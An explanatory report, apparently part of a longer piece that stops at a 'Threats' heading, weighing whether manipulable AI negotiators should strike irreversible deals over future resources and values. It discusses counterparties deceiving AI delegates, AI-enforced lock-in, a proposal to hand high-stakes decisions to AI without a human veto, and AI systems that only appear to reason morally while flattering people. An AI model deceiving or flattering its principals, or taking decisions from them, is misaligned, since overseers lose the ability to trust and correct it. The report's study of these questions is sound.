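# Whether AI negotiators that can be exploited should be trusted with irreversible, high-stakes bargains over values and resources

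## What is being bargained over, and what makes a settlement irreversible

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from an agreement settle on its terms. People often have someone else negotiate for them, as when a house seller hires an agent or a government sends diplomats. Some people and companies now use AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can converse and act on the result. So far the sums are mostly small, but several writers expect such agents to negotiate settlements between states, or between communities with rival moral views, over resources that would shape the very distant future. Such a settlement might be impossible to undo. Yet counterparties with better models or manipulative tactics already take value from AI negotiators, so the question is whether anyone should trust them with a bargain that can't be corrected afterwards.

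In this report, the *principal* is the person, group or state that a negotiator acts for. The negotiator, human or AI, is the *delegate*. The *counterparty* is the other side, including its delegate.

### A bargain with a surplus of 100

Suppose a field is worth 200 to a landowner if she keeps farming it, and a developer could make 300 from it. She should refuse any price below 200, and he should refuse any price above 300. These limits are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each should accept, because anything worse would leave them worse off than no deal. Any price between 200 and 300 leaves both better off, so this is the range of agreement. Its width, 100, is the *surplus*, the total gain the deal creates. At a price p, the landowner gains p − 200 and the developer gains 300 − p. These gains always add up to 100, so the price only determines how the surplus is divided.

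Suppose two competent negotiators would settle at 250, which gives each side a gain of 50. The landowner sends a delegate instead, and the developer's side tricks it into believing that the neighbour is about to sell a similar field for 205. The delegate accepts 210, so the landowner gains 10 rather than 50. The difference of 40 measures the delegate's *exploitability*, which is how much value a counterparty can take from it beyond what a competent, unmanipulated negotiator would concede. The landowner may never find out, because she compares the deal with keeping the field and sees a gain.

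Manipulation can also push the price outside the range. If the developer persuades the delegate that the field floods and is worth only 150 to farm, then selling at 180 looks like a gain of 30 but is actually a loss of 20, while the developer gains 120. The total gain is still 100, so an auditor who checks only whether the deal created value overall will approve it.

A threat, by contrast, needs no deception. Suppose the developer can dam the stream, which would cut the field's value to the landowner to 50, and credibly threatens to do so unless she sells. Her reservation value falls from 200 to 50, so 180 now beats no deal, and even a clear-headed delegate might accept it. A price of 250 is still possible, but an even split of the new range, from 50 to 300, is 175, which is less than the field was worth to her before the threat.

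The talks could also collapse, and the whole 100 would be lost. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describe how AI systems that are good at binding themselves could cause this. Two AIs each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time for either to verify what the other has done, both can be bound before they discover that their demands add up to 120%.

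### Trade between people who disagree about what is good

The field has a price because both sides want money. But *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) shows that people with different moral views can bargain too. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat. She agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at modest cost. Each thinks the deal makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

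Ord calls this *moral trade*, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It can work even between opponents. In another of his examples, two colleagues are each about to give $1,000, one to a gun-rights campaign and the other to a gun-control campaign, and they agree to send both sums to Oxfam instead.

The geometry is the same as with the field. Each possible arrangement has two scores, one for how good it is on each party's moral view. The default is the arrangement that results if the parties do not trade. People who trade freely will consider only arrangements that beat the default on both scores. A party's "moral surplus" is how far an arrangement beats the default on that party's score. Ord leaves the choice among these arrangements to bargaining theory, but he notes that the parties might lose a considerable part of the potential surplus, depending on how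 they negotiate.

Moral trade is easier to exploit than a land sale for two reasons. First, a year of Paul's vegetarianism has no market price, and there is no common unit for comparing his share of the gains with Victoria's, so a lopsided deal is hard to recognize. Second, Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway, because if he would have, her donations buy nothing. Ord calls this the problem of counterfactual trust. As with the flooding field, the deception is a false story about what happens with no deal, and Ord thinks contract law cannot prevent it. He expects the problem to be smallest when the deal is short, such as a year, and when the parties are friends or people of known character.

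Bargains over the long-run future would have neither of those comforts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discuss such bargains in *Convergence and Compromise*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go. The parties are what one might call value communities, groups that share a view of what a good future contains. They would settle, among other things, who gets which resources. Forethought's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives a simple example. Environmentalists who want to preserve natural ecosystems keep the Earth, and utilitarians who want to spread as much joy as possible take the distant galaxies, so both get nearly everything they wanted.

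These bargains would also settle what nobody may do. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry most about threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat many of them in order to extract resources from someone who cares, and carrying out the threat would bring about what the victim most wanted to avoid. A rule against such threats would be very valuable. But a majority could also use prohibitions to ban some good that it does not value and that a minority values above everything else. A delegate that accepted such a ban could lose more for its principal than one that gave up half the territory.

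The parties would also bargain over guarantees, meaning what everyone is owed no matter who holds the territory. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital beings (conscious software, if it ever exists) but could improve it with few resources, a minority who did care could offer them something in return for that protection.

All this looks most attractive when the communities want different things. Where two of them value resources linearly, so that the thousandth galaxy is worth as much to them as the first, and want to use the galaxies in incompatible ways, Forethought expects much less gain from trade. It adds that the outcome of any such bargain depends sensitively on who has power and on what would happen without an agreement. Its optimism also depends on the negotiators, which it imagines as enormous numbers of superintelligent delegates (AI systems far more capable than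 any person) with abundant time to look for deals that suit everyone, not as delegates that a cleverer counterparty could talk into a bad deal.

### Why a settlement might never come undone

Either Victoria or Paul can end their deal at any time. If she finds out after a year that he was going to give up meat anyway, she can stop donating, and the mistake has cost her 1% of a year's income. An *irreversible settlement* is an agreement that the losing side can neither undo later nor be fully compensated for. A settlement can be irreversible for three different reasons, which need not occur together.

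The plainest kind of irreversibility is physical, as when an ancient forest is felled or fuel is burned. The winner can often still compensate the loser with something else of equal worth. The loss becomes final when nothing the winner has would count as compensation. A community that held the forest sacred will not accept that money makes up for losing it, and bargains between value communities would involve many goods like this.

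A settlement is strategically irreversible when no one can make the winner renegotiate, even if the resource still exists, untouched, in the wrong hands. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sketches a case in which rival powers could agree to share future resources while neither knows who will end up ahead. Once one pulls ahead, it has nothing to gain from talks. Space could make such a lead permanent. According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company that seized the solar system's unowned resources might command a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth, and could outgrow all its rivals without attacking them.

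Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) extends the point to star systems. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever holds it first can hold it indefinitely. Some trading might follow, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one, whether that was set by auction, treaty or first claim. The race to claim star systems would be short, since MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A party that signed away its right to launch and changed its mind a century later would start that far behind its rivals.

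The last reason a settlement can be irreversible is institutional, because somebody has entrenched the terms and somebody enforces them. Institutions of this kind are familiar but unreliable. Great powers have no higher authority to hold them to a treaty, and the 2026 Forethought paper concedes that damaged reputations and one-off sanctions are often too weak to hold a deal together when a party gains by breaking it. Leaders die, their successors want other things, and new technology upsets the balance that made the terms acceptable.

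Some writers think advanced AI could remove most of these leaks at once. The fullest version of the argument is in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and Forethought's 2025 essay retells it. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A dominant power that wants a constitution to last could train an AGI that understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal. To give the AGI the means, it could build every military and police AI to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building ones that do not. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster destroys them all. As the working systems learn and change, it could reload the original to check whether they have drifted, much as if a court could ask the drafters of the US Constitution what they meant.

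Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, but they would also need to verify that all the police and military AIs on both sides were loyal to the treaty. That requires reading an AI's goals from its internal workings far more reliably than anyone can today, and MacAskill claims only that this should be possible in principle.

A settlement can also become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years, uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A settlement with an expiry date could become permanent in the same way if the side that benefited used the term to ensure that nobody could refuse to renew it.

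People disagree about how seriously to take this. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that an immortal agent does not necessarily keep its values. He argued that firms, cities and nations are close to immortal but change their values all the time, and that software is immortal too but rots. He thought the argument required a single power to take over the world, which he doubted would happen, and he added that even such a power would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. Some who make the argument are also unsure of it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, lists lock-in among the weak points in his own case for the importance of this century and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

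The later work answers some of Hanson's points better than others. Reloading the original system directly addresses the worry about drift, though nobody has tried anything like it at this scale. Defensible star systems would make a division between several powers permanent, even without a world takeover. Nobody has tested whether anyone could build an enforcer that follows a text faithfully and also responds sensibly to cases its drafters never imagined.

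A bargain is irreversible in practice if its terms outlast the losing side's ability to do anything about them. Hanson is attacking the claim that terms could last forever, so much of this dispute doesn't matter for bargaining. A community that signed away most of what it cared about would take little comfort in the chance that the arrangement might decay after ten thousand years, or even three hundred.

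### What the question is

If a shop buys its weekly stock through the delegate that gives away 40 out of every 100, then notices the problem and replaces it after five weeks, the shop loses 200. If the same delegate negotiates a settlement that pays out every year and that nobody can reopen, the loss is 40 a year for as long as the terms hold. The delegate is equally flawed in both cases, but the total loss is the size of the error multiplied by the time it takes to correct, and in the settlement that time has no limit. A principal who bargains only once over the long-run future also has no later bargain in which to use what it learned, as the shop did.

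So a flaw that is tolerable in reversible deals may be intolerable in one that no one can correct. Refusing to deal can also be risky, because if a rival pulls ahead while a principal holds off, the lack of an agreement becomes permanent too. Human negotiators also have flaws. Whether to use an exploitable AI delegate for an irreversible settlement therefore depends on whether the expected loss is larger than the loss from sending people or postponing the talks, and on whether approvals, limits and checks could reduce it enough.

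There are three competing positions. The first is that nobody should settle such matters until people understand the post-AGI world, and their own values, much better than they do now. The second is that AI delegates should be allowed to strike some deals early, because certain bargains are possible only while no one knows who will come out ahead. The third is that AI delegates should be allowed to search for terms and argue over them, but only their principals should be able to commit to a deal.

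## The case for waiting

For AI delegates, waiting means making no irreversible bargains until the delegates are much harder to exploit. Some philosophers would require humans to wait too.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill call their proposal the *long reflection*. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable, and only then take permanent, large-scale steps such as settling other star systems. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) places the reflection as the middle stage of human history, between present dangers and whatever people decide to build.

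*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill starts his argument from past moral error. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, yet he defended slavery because he thought some people could live well only if others were slaves. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views just as bad without noticing. He imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what matters, and in another interview he suggests a million years. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, he says, a reflection of that length is like someone thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

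He also considers dividing the universe among everyone alive, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. He expects that would go fairly well, but he worries that if some moral view is correct, many owners might miss it, and by then they would already own the galaxies.

In the meantime, he thinks AI systems could do moral philosophy and offer people arguments, but people should make the judgements, or hand them over gradually across a very long period. He says that telling a capable AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". Letting an AI delegate sign a settlement between value communities comes close to this, and a counterparty would also be trying to influence the AI's answer.

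MacAskill remains cautious in his recent work but is less attached to the long reflection. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) advises acting as if we have almost no idea what the best achievable futures look like, in which case committing to one now would be a great mistake. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one possible version of a broader goal, a society on course for an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is. Such a society stays on course partly because many different futures remain possible.

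In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Wei Dai argues that more time to think will not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and mostly don't realise it. They are also easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship or arguments that merely sound plausible. If he is right, neither replacing the AI delegate with a human nor giving the principal the final decision removes the problem.

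### What it costs to choose permanently

Economists have a more exact version of this argument. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied wild land that a developer can build on but nobody can restore. If people will later learn how much the wild land is worth, leaving it alone today has extra value because they can still use what they learn. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD's account of cost-benefit analysis calls this extra value *quasi-option value* and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

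Suppose an offer will turn out to be worth either 80 or 0 to a principal, at even odds, and having no deal is worth 30. Accepting now is worth 40 on average, so a principal that had to make a final decision today should sign. If it can wait and find out what the offer is worth, it will accept at 80 and refuse at 0, keeping the 30. Waiting is therefore worth 55, the average of 80 and 30, which is 15 more than signing today.

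The gain of 15 from waiting comes entirely from being able to refuse the deal if it proves worthless. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, because the calculation uses plain averages. If the principal learns nothing while it waits, it gains nothing, because it will face the same average of 40 later. It also gains nothing by waiting if the deal is reversible. Signing now would then average 55 too, because the principal could cancel a worthless deal and fall back on the 30.

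The offer might not survive the wait, however. If it survives with probability q, and the principal gets 30 otherwise, then:

- Accepting now is worth 40.
- Waiting is worth 55q + 30(1 − q), which simplifies to 30 + 25q.

The principal should wait when q, the chance that the offer survives, exceeds 0.4. Waiting is worth 47.5 if q is 0.7. If q is 0.3, waiting is worth only 37.5 and the principal should sign, even though there is still something to learn.

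Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning, given that one waits, from the net value of waiting, which also counts the risk of losing the offer. In the example, the value of learning is 15q, because the information is useful only if the offer survives, and the net value of waiting is 25q − 10. At q = 0.3, the value of learning is 4.5 but the net value of waiting is −2.5. Showing that there is a lot left to learn about the far future is therefore not enough to show that anyone should wait.

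Nobody has a credible estimate of q for a treaty about galaxies. But the example shows that the argument for waiting holds only if the deal is permanent, useful information is on its way, and there is a decent chance that the offer will still be there.

### What a manipulator does to the calculation

So far the principal has had the right numbers. An exploitable delegate may not, and the counterparty can tamper with any of them.

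Suppose q is really 0.7, so that waiting is worth 47.5 and signing is worth 40. If the counterparty persuades the delegate that the chance of the good outcome is 80% rather than 50%, signing appears to be worth 64 and waiting only 58, so the delegate signs. The counterparty could instead invent a rival bidder, so that the delegate thinks the offer has only a 30% chance of surviving. Waiting then appears to be worth 37.5, and the delegate also signs. Or the counterparty could convince the delegate that having no deal is worth 10 rather than 30. Waiting then appears to be worth 34.5, which is again less than the 40 from signing, so the delegate signs.

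Any one of these lies is enough. The delegate reasons correctly in all three cases, so checking its arithmetic would reveal no errors. The damage is worse if the offer was bad to begin with. For example, if the true chance of the good outcome is only one in four, signing is worth 20, and the principal would have done better to refuse outright.

A principal that makes honest mistakes will sign some deals too early and turn down others that it should have taken, but a counterparty will push it only toward mistakes that benefit the counterparty. This is the best reason to have a flat rule against permanent deals instead of carefully calculating the value of each one. The rule doesn't depend on numbers that the other side can influence, though it will also reject some good deals.

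Waiting does not by itself protect the delegate from exploitation. If the delegate spends the interval talking mainly to the counterparty, it may end up more deceived than when it started. A counterparty that expects to grow stronger may also want delay, and will then encourage the delegate to be cautious.

### Consent before reflection

The worked example also assumes that the principal knows how to score the outcomes. The principal may not know whether the offer will turn out to be worth 80 or 0, but it knows which outcome would be worth 80. People deciding about the far future may not know how to score the possible outcomes.

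Forethought compares exploitable AI negotiators to children, whom the law stops from signing long-term employment contracts, taking on debt or marrying. Some children want to do these things, but adults stop them because they suspect that children don't understand what they would be giving up.

The objection is that people may regret a bargain because they reasoned poorly when they made it. Someone might sell their claim on future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they already have, and later see many things they could have done with those resources, for themselves or for causes they care about. Their reasoning was poor at the time, and they would say so however events had turned out. The same could happen to someone who trades on a moral view that they later reject. This differs from insuring a house that never burns down, where the owner loses the premium but the decision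 was sensible when they made it.

Russia in the 1990s shows how this can happen on a large scale. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they voluntarily sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with extreme wealth. Forethought adds that such errors would be harder to recover from if people could no longer earn the wealth back by working.

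The comparison with children understates the problem. A child's parents have already grown up and can judge a contract on the child's behalf, but nobody has lived through the period these bargains concern. Forethought considers allowing such deals only for those who can demonstrate real understanding, but it admits that people already argue about where to set that bar for organ donation and euthanasia. Whoever wrote the test would also have to do so without having reflected for 10,000 years.

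### Waiting is a choice too

The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the damage it prevents, and this applies to a policy of waiting too. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity might need a world government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, to remove the danger of nuclear war. But the long reflection is supposed to examine such decisions before anyone makes them. It is also supposed to examine whether to enhance people intellectually, yet MacAskill hopes that enhanced people might take part in it. Rival powers might likewise need to negotiate a binding settlement before any of them felt safe enough to wait.

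Replying to critics in the discussion under Dai's essay, Ord granted that dealing with all the dangers first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification, though he still thinks the order is roughly right. He would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people had shown that the risk was low, found a safer version, or learned that they couldn't avoid the step. This is a good answer to the charge that the plan is impossible, but it means accepting that some permanent choices may come before the reflection is over, and somebody has to say which. One candidate is the kind of deal that is possible only while the parties don't know who is ahead, and Forethought thinks at least some of those are worth making early.

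Lukas Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value, but doubts it is worth as much as its supporters often claim. Their argument depends on careful, well-meaning people being in charge later to use those options well. But if such people are in charge, most of the worst futures have already been avoided. Gloor fears futures in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people have no control. The figure of 55 has the same weakness, because it holds only if the principal who discovers the offer is worthless can still refuse it.

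### A wait that never ends

Hanson (2021) argues in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* that the wait could become permanent. Many small everyday choices add up over decades to changes that are impractical to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something like a world government. People would get used to a static world and come to admire it, and if ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong the wait forever.

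The quality of the thinking might also decline. According to *the long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critique of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, people who reason badly about the world lose out in war, trade and engineering. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they are fun to believe or because doubters are shunned. If the economy also stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, and moral argument would become a way to claim a larger share. MacAskill's book proposes discouraging lying and brainwashing during the wait, but according to the critique, social pressure can distort a debate even when nobody lies.

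Ord says Hanson is attacking a straw man, since neither Ord nor MacAskill proposed banning all change. Ord is optimistic because about three thousand years of moral progress happened with no formal structure, and he would be wary of imposing one now. Dai is less confident. He sees no way to guarantee that the early stages stay on course, and he thinks people might end the process too soon out of overconfidence.

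The objection is weaker against delaying bargains than against a general freeze. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. A rule against permanent settlements over space would not restrict research, growth or ordinary trade. But it would still favour whoever is strongest when it begins, because that party could use the wait to secure its position.

### Who would enforce it

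Enforcing the wait is the hardest part. Stocker points out that whoever breaks it first might gain enormously by claiming the galaxy while everyone else is still debating. The fear of being second could be enough to make someone break it, much as the Allies built nuclear weapons to keep the Axis from having them first. And once people expect somebody to defect, they have less reason to hold back.

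In the worked example, a small drop in each rival's chance of waiting undoes the case for waiting. Suppose the offer survives only if ten rivals all wait. If each independently has a 95% chance of waiting, q is about 0.6 and the principal should still wait. If each has a 90% chance, q falls to about 0.35 and the principal should sign now. The rivals can make the same calculation, which will make them even less likely to wait. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold everyone to the wait, and creating those would be another major decision made before the reflection had begun.

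A principal can refuse a bad treaty without anyone's permission, so delaying only its own signature requires no enforcement. But it can't on its own stop its rivals from making deals with one another or seizing the resources.

A shorter wait would be easier to maintain. Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could finish the reflection in days, but replies that the years spent building it would carry the same dangers. The length needed also depends on what people are waiting for. Within a few years, developers might produce AI delegates that are much harder to fool, and experimenters could test them on reversible deals in the meantime. But Ord thinks that working out what is worth wanting would ideally take thousands of years, and no government has ever held its rivals to an agreement for that long.

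## The case for making some deals early and letting AI systems make them

Waiting helps if a principal can learn something and still take the offer afterwards, but some offers disappear because of what people learn. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house, but once it has struck, it's too late to insure against it.

Forethought's 2026 paper on locking in agreements, by Fin Moorhouse, argues that people would have to make some bargains about the long-run future before or early in an *intelligence explosion*, because afterwards everyone would know who had come out ahead. An intelligence explosion is a period when AI speeds up its own development and, with it, progress in most other fields.

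### Three kinds of deal

Some of these deals are about who gets the larger share. For example, the United States and China could agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise take everything. This resembles mutual insurance, where people pay into a shared fund and those who fall ill draw on it.

Other deals depend on how large the total stock of resources turns out to be. Suppose Annie and Bob don't know whether governments will one day auction sunlight or stars to private owners. Each will have 100 units if that happens and 10 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average, which is 55. Bob dislikes risk and values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. So Bob promises Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she promises him 8 if it is small. Both gain from this. Annie will have either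 130 or 2, an average of 66, while Bob will have either 70 or 18, which he values the same as a guaranteed 35.5. Two people with the same attitude to risk can also trade this way if one of them cares more about owning resources in a world where they could relieve a great deal of wild animal suffering.

The third kind depends on which moral view proves right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that long reflection will vindicate totalism, the view that a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains. Ava thinks a unit of resources would do 100 times as much good if totalism is vindicated, while Ben values resources equally either way. Each expects to have 50 units in both cases. Ben agrees to give Ava all 50 of his units if totalism is vindicated, and she agrees to give him 6 of hers if it isn't. His expected holdings rise from 50 to 50.4 units, and her expected moral impact, by her own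 count, rises from 545 to about 1,040. She can't do much better with Ben, because he has no more units to offer if totalism is vindicated. In a large market where few people shared her view, she could multiply her impact by about nine. The limit is ten, however high she thinks the stakes are, because she is putting all her resources into an outcome with a one-in-ten chance.

Someone has to decide whether totalism won, and Forethought suggests an AI arbiter. The parties would agree beforehand on the developer, the date, the wording of the question and the fairness tests the model must pass. But choosing the model and the wording is itself a negotiation, and a counterparty that can steer Ava's delegate could get it to accept a question whose wording almost determines the answer.

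### Two powers and 10,000 units

The deal between great powers has the largest stakes, and Forethought illustrates it with simple numbers. Two powers each control 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one will win a race and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Both think they are equally likely to win.

Both powers have logarithmic utility, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units is log₁₀ r, so winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. A power with probability p of winning therefore has an expected utility of 4p, the same as it would get from a guaranteed 10^(4p) units. At even odds, that is 10², or 100 units.

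An even split would guarantee each side 5,000 units, fifty times what the gamble is worth. Each should accept any share above 100 units, so the surplus from a deal is the 9,800 units left after giving each side 100. Today's 10 units don't affect the calculation because, in the model, the race will happen unless the powers agree to share.

If one side has probability p of winning the race, the surplus is 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)). It shrinks as one side pulls ahead, because the minimum the leader would accept to give up the race rises much faster than the other side's minimum falls.

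| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Other side's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader will accept an even split if the utility of 5,000 units is at least 4p. The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so p can be at most 0.925. The same limit applies to the other side's chance, 1 − p, so both sides prefer an even split to the race when p is between roughly 8% and 92%. Outside that range, both sides still prefer some deal to the race, but the deal has to favor the side more likely to win. When p is 99%, the leader will demand at least 91% of the total.

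When a power that has fallen behind waits for its luck to change, the expected surplus from a deal shrinks. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and news due next year will move that to either 90% or 70%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,409 today. Next year it will be 6,016 if the leader's chance rises or 9,353 if it falls, an average of about 7,685, because bad news for the trailing side lowers the surplus more than good news raises it. The same holds from any starting point if both sides are rational and share their information, since they then can't expect the odds to drift in a known direction.

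The leader may be the one that wants to wait. If the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, the leader gets 5,789 units by signing today, but it values the prospect of next year's deal as much as a guaranteed 6,091. The trailing side gets 4,211 today and values the prospect of next year's deal at only 3,759. The trailing side can therefore offer the leader 6,150 now and keep 3,850, which leaves both better off than waiting.

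This depends heavily on how much the powers dislike risk. If they were less risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of resources, the gamble at even odds would be worth about 2,550 units to each side, and an even split would suit both only when p was between about 30% and 70%. If they valued resources linearly, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5, slightly more than half the total, and they would gain nothing from sharing. Will MacAskill warns in his summary of *Convergence and Compromise* that many groups might value resources linearly once superintelligence has satisfied their other wants. If he is right, that is another reason to bargain early, though a government that already foresaw this change in itself might not bother.

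### When one side has the odds wrong

The calculation also assumes that each side values its own prospects correctly, though it leaves room for considerable honest optimism. If both powers are equally optimistic, some division can still satisfy them both unless each puts its own chance above about 92.5%.

Manipulation is a much bigger problem. Suppose the odds are even, but the counterparty persuades a power's delegate that the other side has a 90% chance. Conceding the leader's minimum of 3,981 and splitting the rest then looks reasonable, but it leaves the delegate's principal with about 3,011 units rather than 5,000. A more gullible delegate could do far worse, because at even odds a division of 101 units to 9,899 still beats the race for both sides, although the counterparty gets nearly all the gains. The larger the surplus, the more a delegate can give away without breaking the rule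 that a deal must beat no deal.

A deceived delegate can break that rule too. If its principal actually has a 90% chance of winning, racing is worth 3,981 units, but a delegate that believes the chance is 50% will accept any deal worth more than 100.

Forethought hopes that shared ignorance will make early deals fairer. It compares these deals to a thought experiment used by John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it. The comparison works only if both sides are about equally ignorant, and a power with better AI may also be able to forecast the race better than the other side. Moorhouse recognises that people may sign unwise deals and proposes safeguards, including caps on what anyone can stake and clauses that void badly conceived deals.

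Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested taking the idea of voiding clauses further when Moorhouse presented the paper on a discussion forum in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026). The parties could agree only on general principles of exchange and leave wiser successors to work out the terms. A manipulator would then have less to gain from today's delegate, though somebody would still have to choose the principles. Cotton-Barratt also doubted the three categories, and guessed that truly wise deals would look quite different from any in the paper.

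Even if the powers sign a deal while the odds are close, one of them may later discover that it could break the deal and take everything. Forethought suggests that they could grow in step, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both sides vulnerable. They could also build a joint military controlled by AI systems that enforce the terms. Either plan could fail if one side can secretly build the decisive technology. Moorhouse is fairly unsure that such a deal could hold, but more hopeful than not.

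The commenter OscarD, replying to finm, would rather have the two powers build one superintelligence together than divide the universe into two camps that might fight or threaten each other. Each government presumably believes that its own values would win a fair moral inquiry, so each might expect such a system to side with it. That would give them a reason to make a deal, one that Moorhouse's model leaves out because his deals work even when the parties agree on the odds of every outcome. Michael Dickens replied that two powers able to cooperate this closely should first agree not to build superintelligence until people broadly agree on how to do it safely.

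### What cheap bargaining could find

Human diplomats could also negotiate early deals, but part of the argument for using AI is that human negotiation is slow and expensive, so people look only for the most obvious bargains. Among 100 value communities there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three, more than any foreign ministry could explore. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that huge numbers of superintelligent delegates could explore them all, at a cost that is tiny compared with the gains.

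Many of those gains would come from ordinary differences in taste. Some communities might want planets they can live on, while others want to preserve beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some might want their resources soon, while others might not mind waiting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe "hybrid" goods. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Each group might get nearly as much from that society as it would from controlling all the resources itself.

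Similar values don't guarantee good trades. Two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god to worship may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Easier bargaining could also help with deals that need many participants. In Forethought's paper, Ava might find it too great a sacrifice to shift her resources toward worlds with high moral stakes on her own, yet gladly do so if thousands of like-minded people each shifted a little. Today such a group becomes harder to coordinate as it grows, and any member can hold out for better terms. AI delegates would make coordination easier, but a delegate that is good at bargaining might also be good at holding out.

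Will MacAskill thinks trade between groups is the most likely route to a near-best future. Even so, he puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only about 5–10% of the best achievable. If negotiating took little effort, exploiters would benefit too, because a community with better delegates could try many more ways of misleading a weaker one.

### Letting AI decide what to want

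A more radical argument is that AI should choose the goals as well as find the deals. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that can revise their values through moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog is a pen name of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought.

Adelstein cites the same history of moral error that MacAskill uses to argue for a long reflection, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He doesn't expect people to correct themselves in time, even with good advice. People who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he thinks most people would ignore an AI that told them to take wild animal suffering seriously. But developers could build AI systems to be compassionate and scrupulous, and those systems could also reason better and faster than people. He guesses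 that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that a future with no moral guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

He also rejects keeping a human veto, comparing it to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But Carlsen's record shows he is the better player, and no AI has a comparable record of dividing galaxies. A veto might also catch problems other than poor judgment, such as a counterparty fooling the AI.

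Adelstein would hand over power only to AI systems that have no hidden hostile aims, are excellent at philosophy, are far more intelligent than people, have stable preferences and are unwilling to lock in their values too early. They must also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. He says current systems lack stable preferences, so his argument doesn't support giving today's models this power. If a handover happens early, he wants a legal process for people to take back control. He adds that leaving power with humans can also be irreversible, since people have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods.

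His list of conditions doesn't include resistance to manipulation. The closest condition is that an AI's desires should change only for good reasons, but he also wants it to change its mind when it hears a better moral argument. A counterparty would have a strong incentive to supply arguments that only look better. Success at running a company would also be weak evidence that an AI can resist manipulation, because few people would spend a fortune trying to corrupt its ethics for an ordinary business deal.

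To prevent a takeover by whoever builds the AI, Adelstein suggests requiring models from rival developers to agree on a plan. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that conspirators could manipulate every model. The reply was that some handovers would be bad, and that the proposal covers only smart, reflective and virtuous systems, though a virtuous system can still be deceived.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI couldn't reason morally as people do. But he worries that developers might build systems that only appear to do so while telling people what they want to hear. People disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like, so developers have no agreed set of right answers to train on. A delegate that tells people what they want to hear might go along with the counterparty as readily as with its principal.

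### Threats

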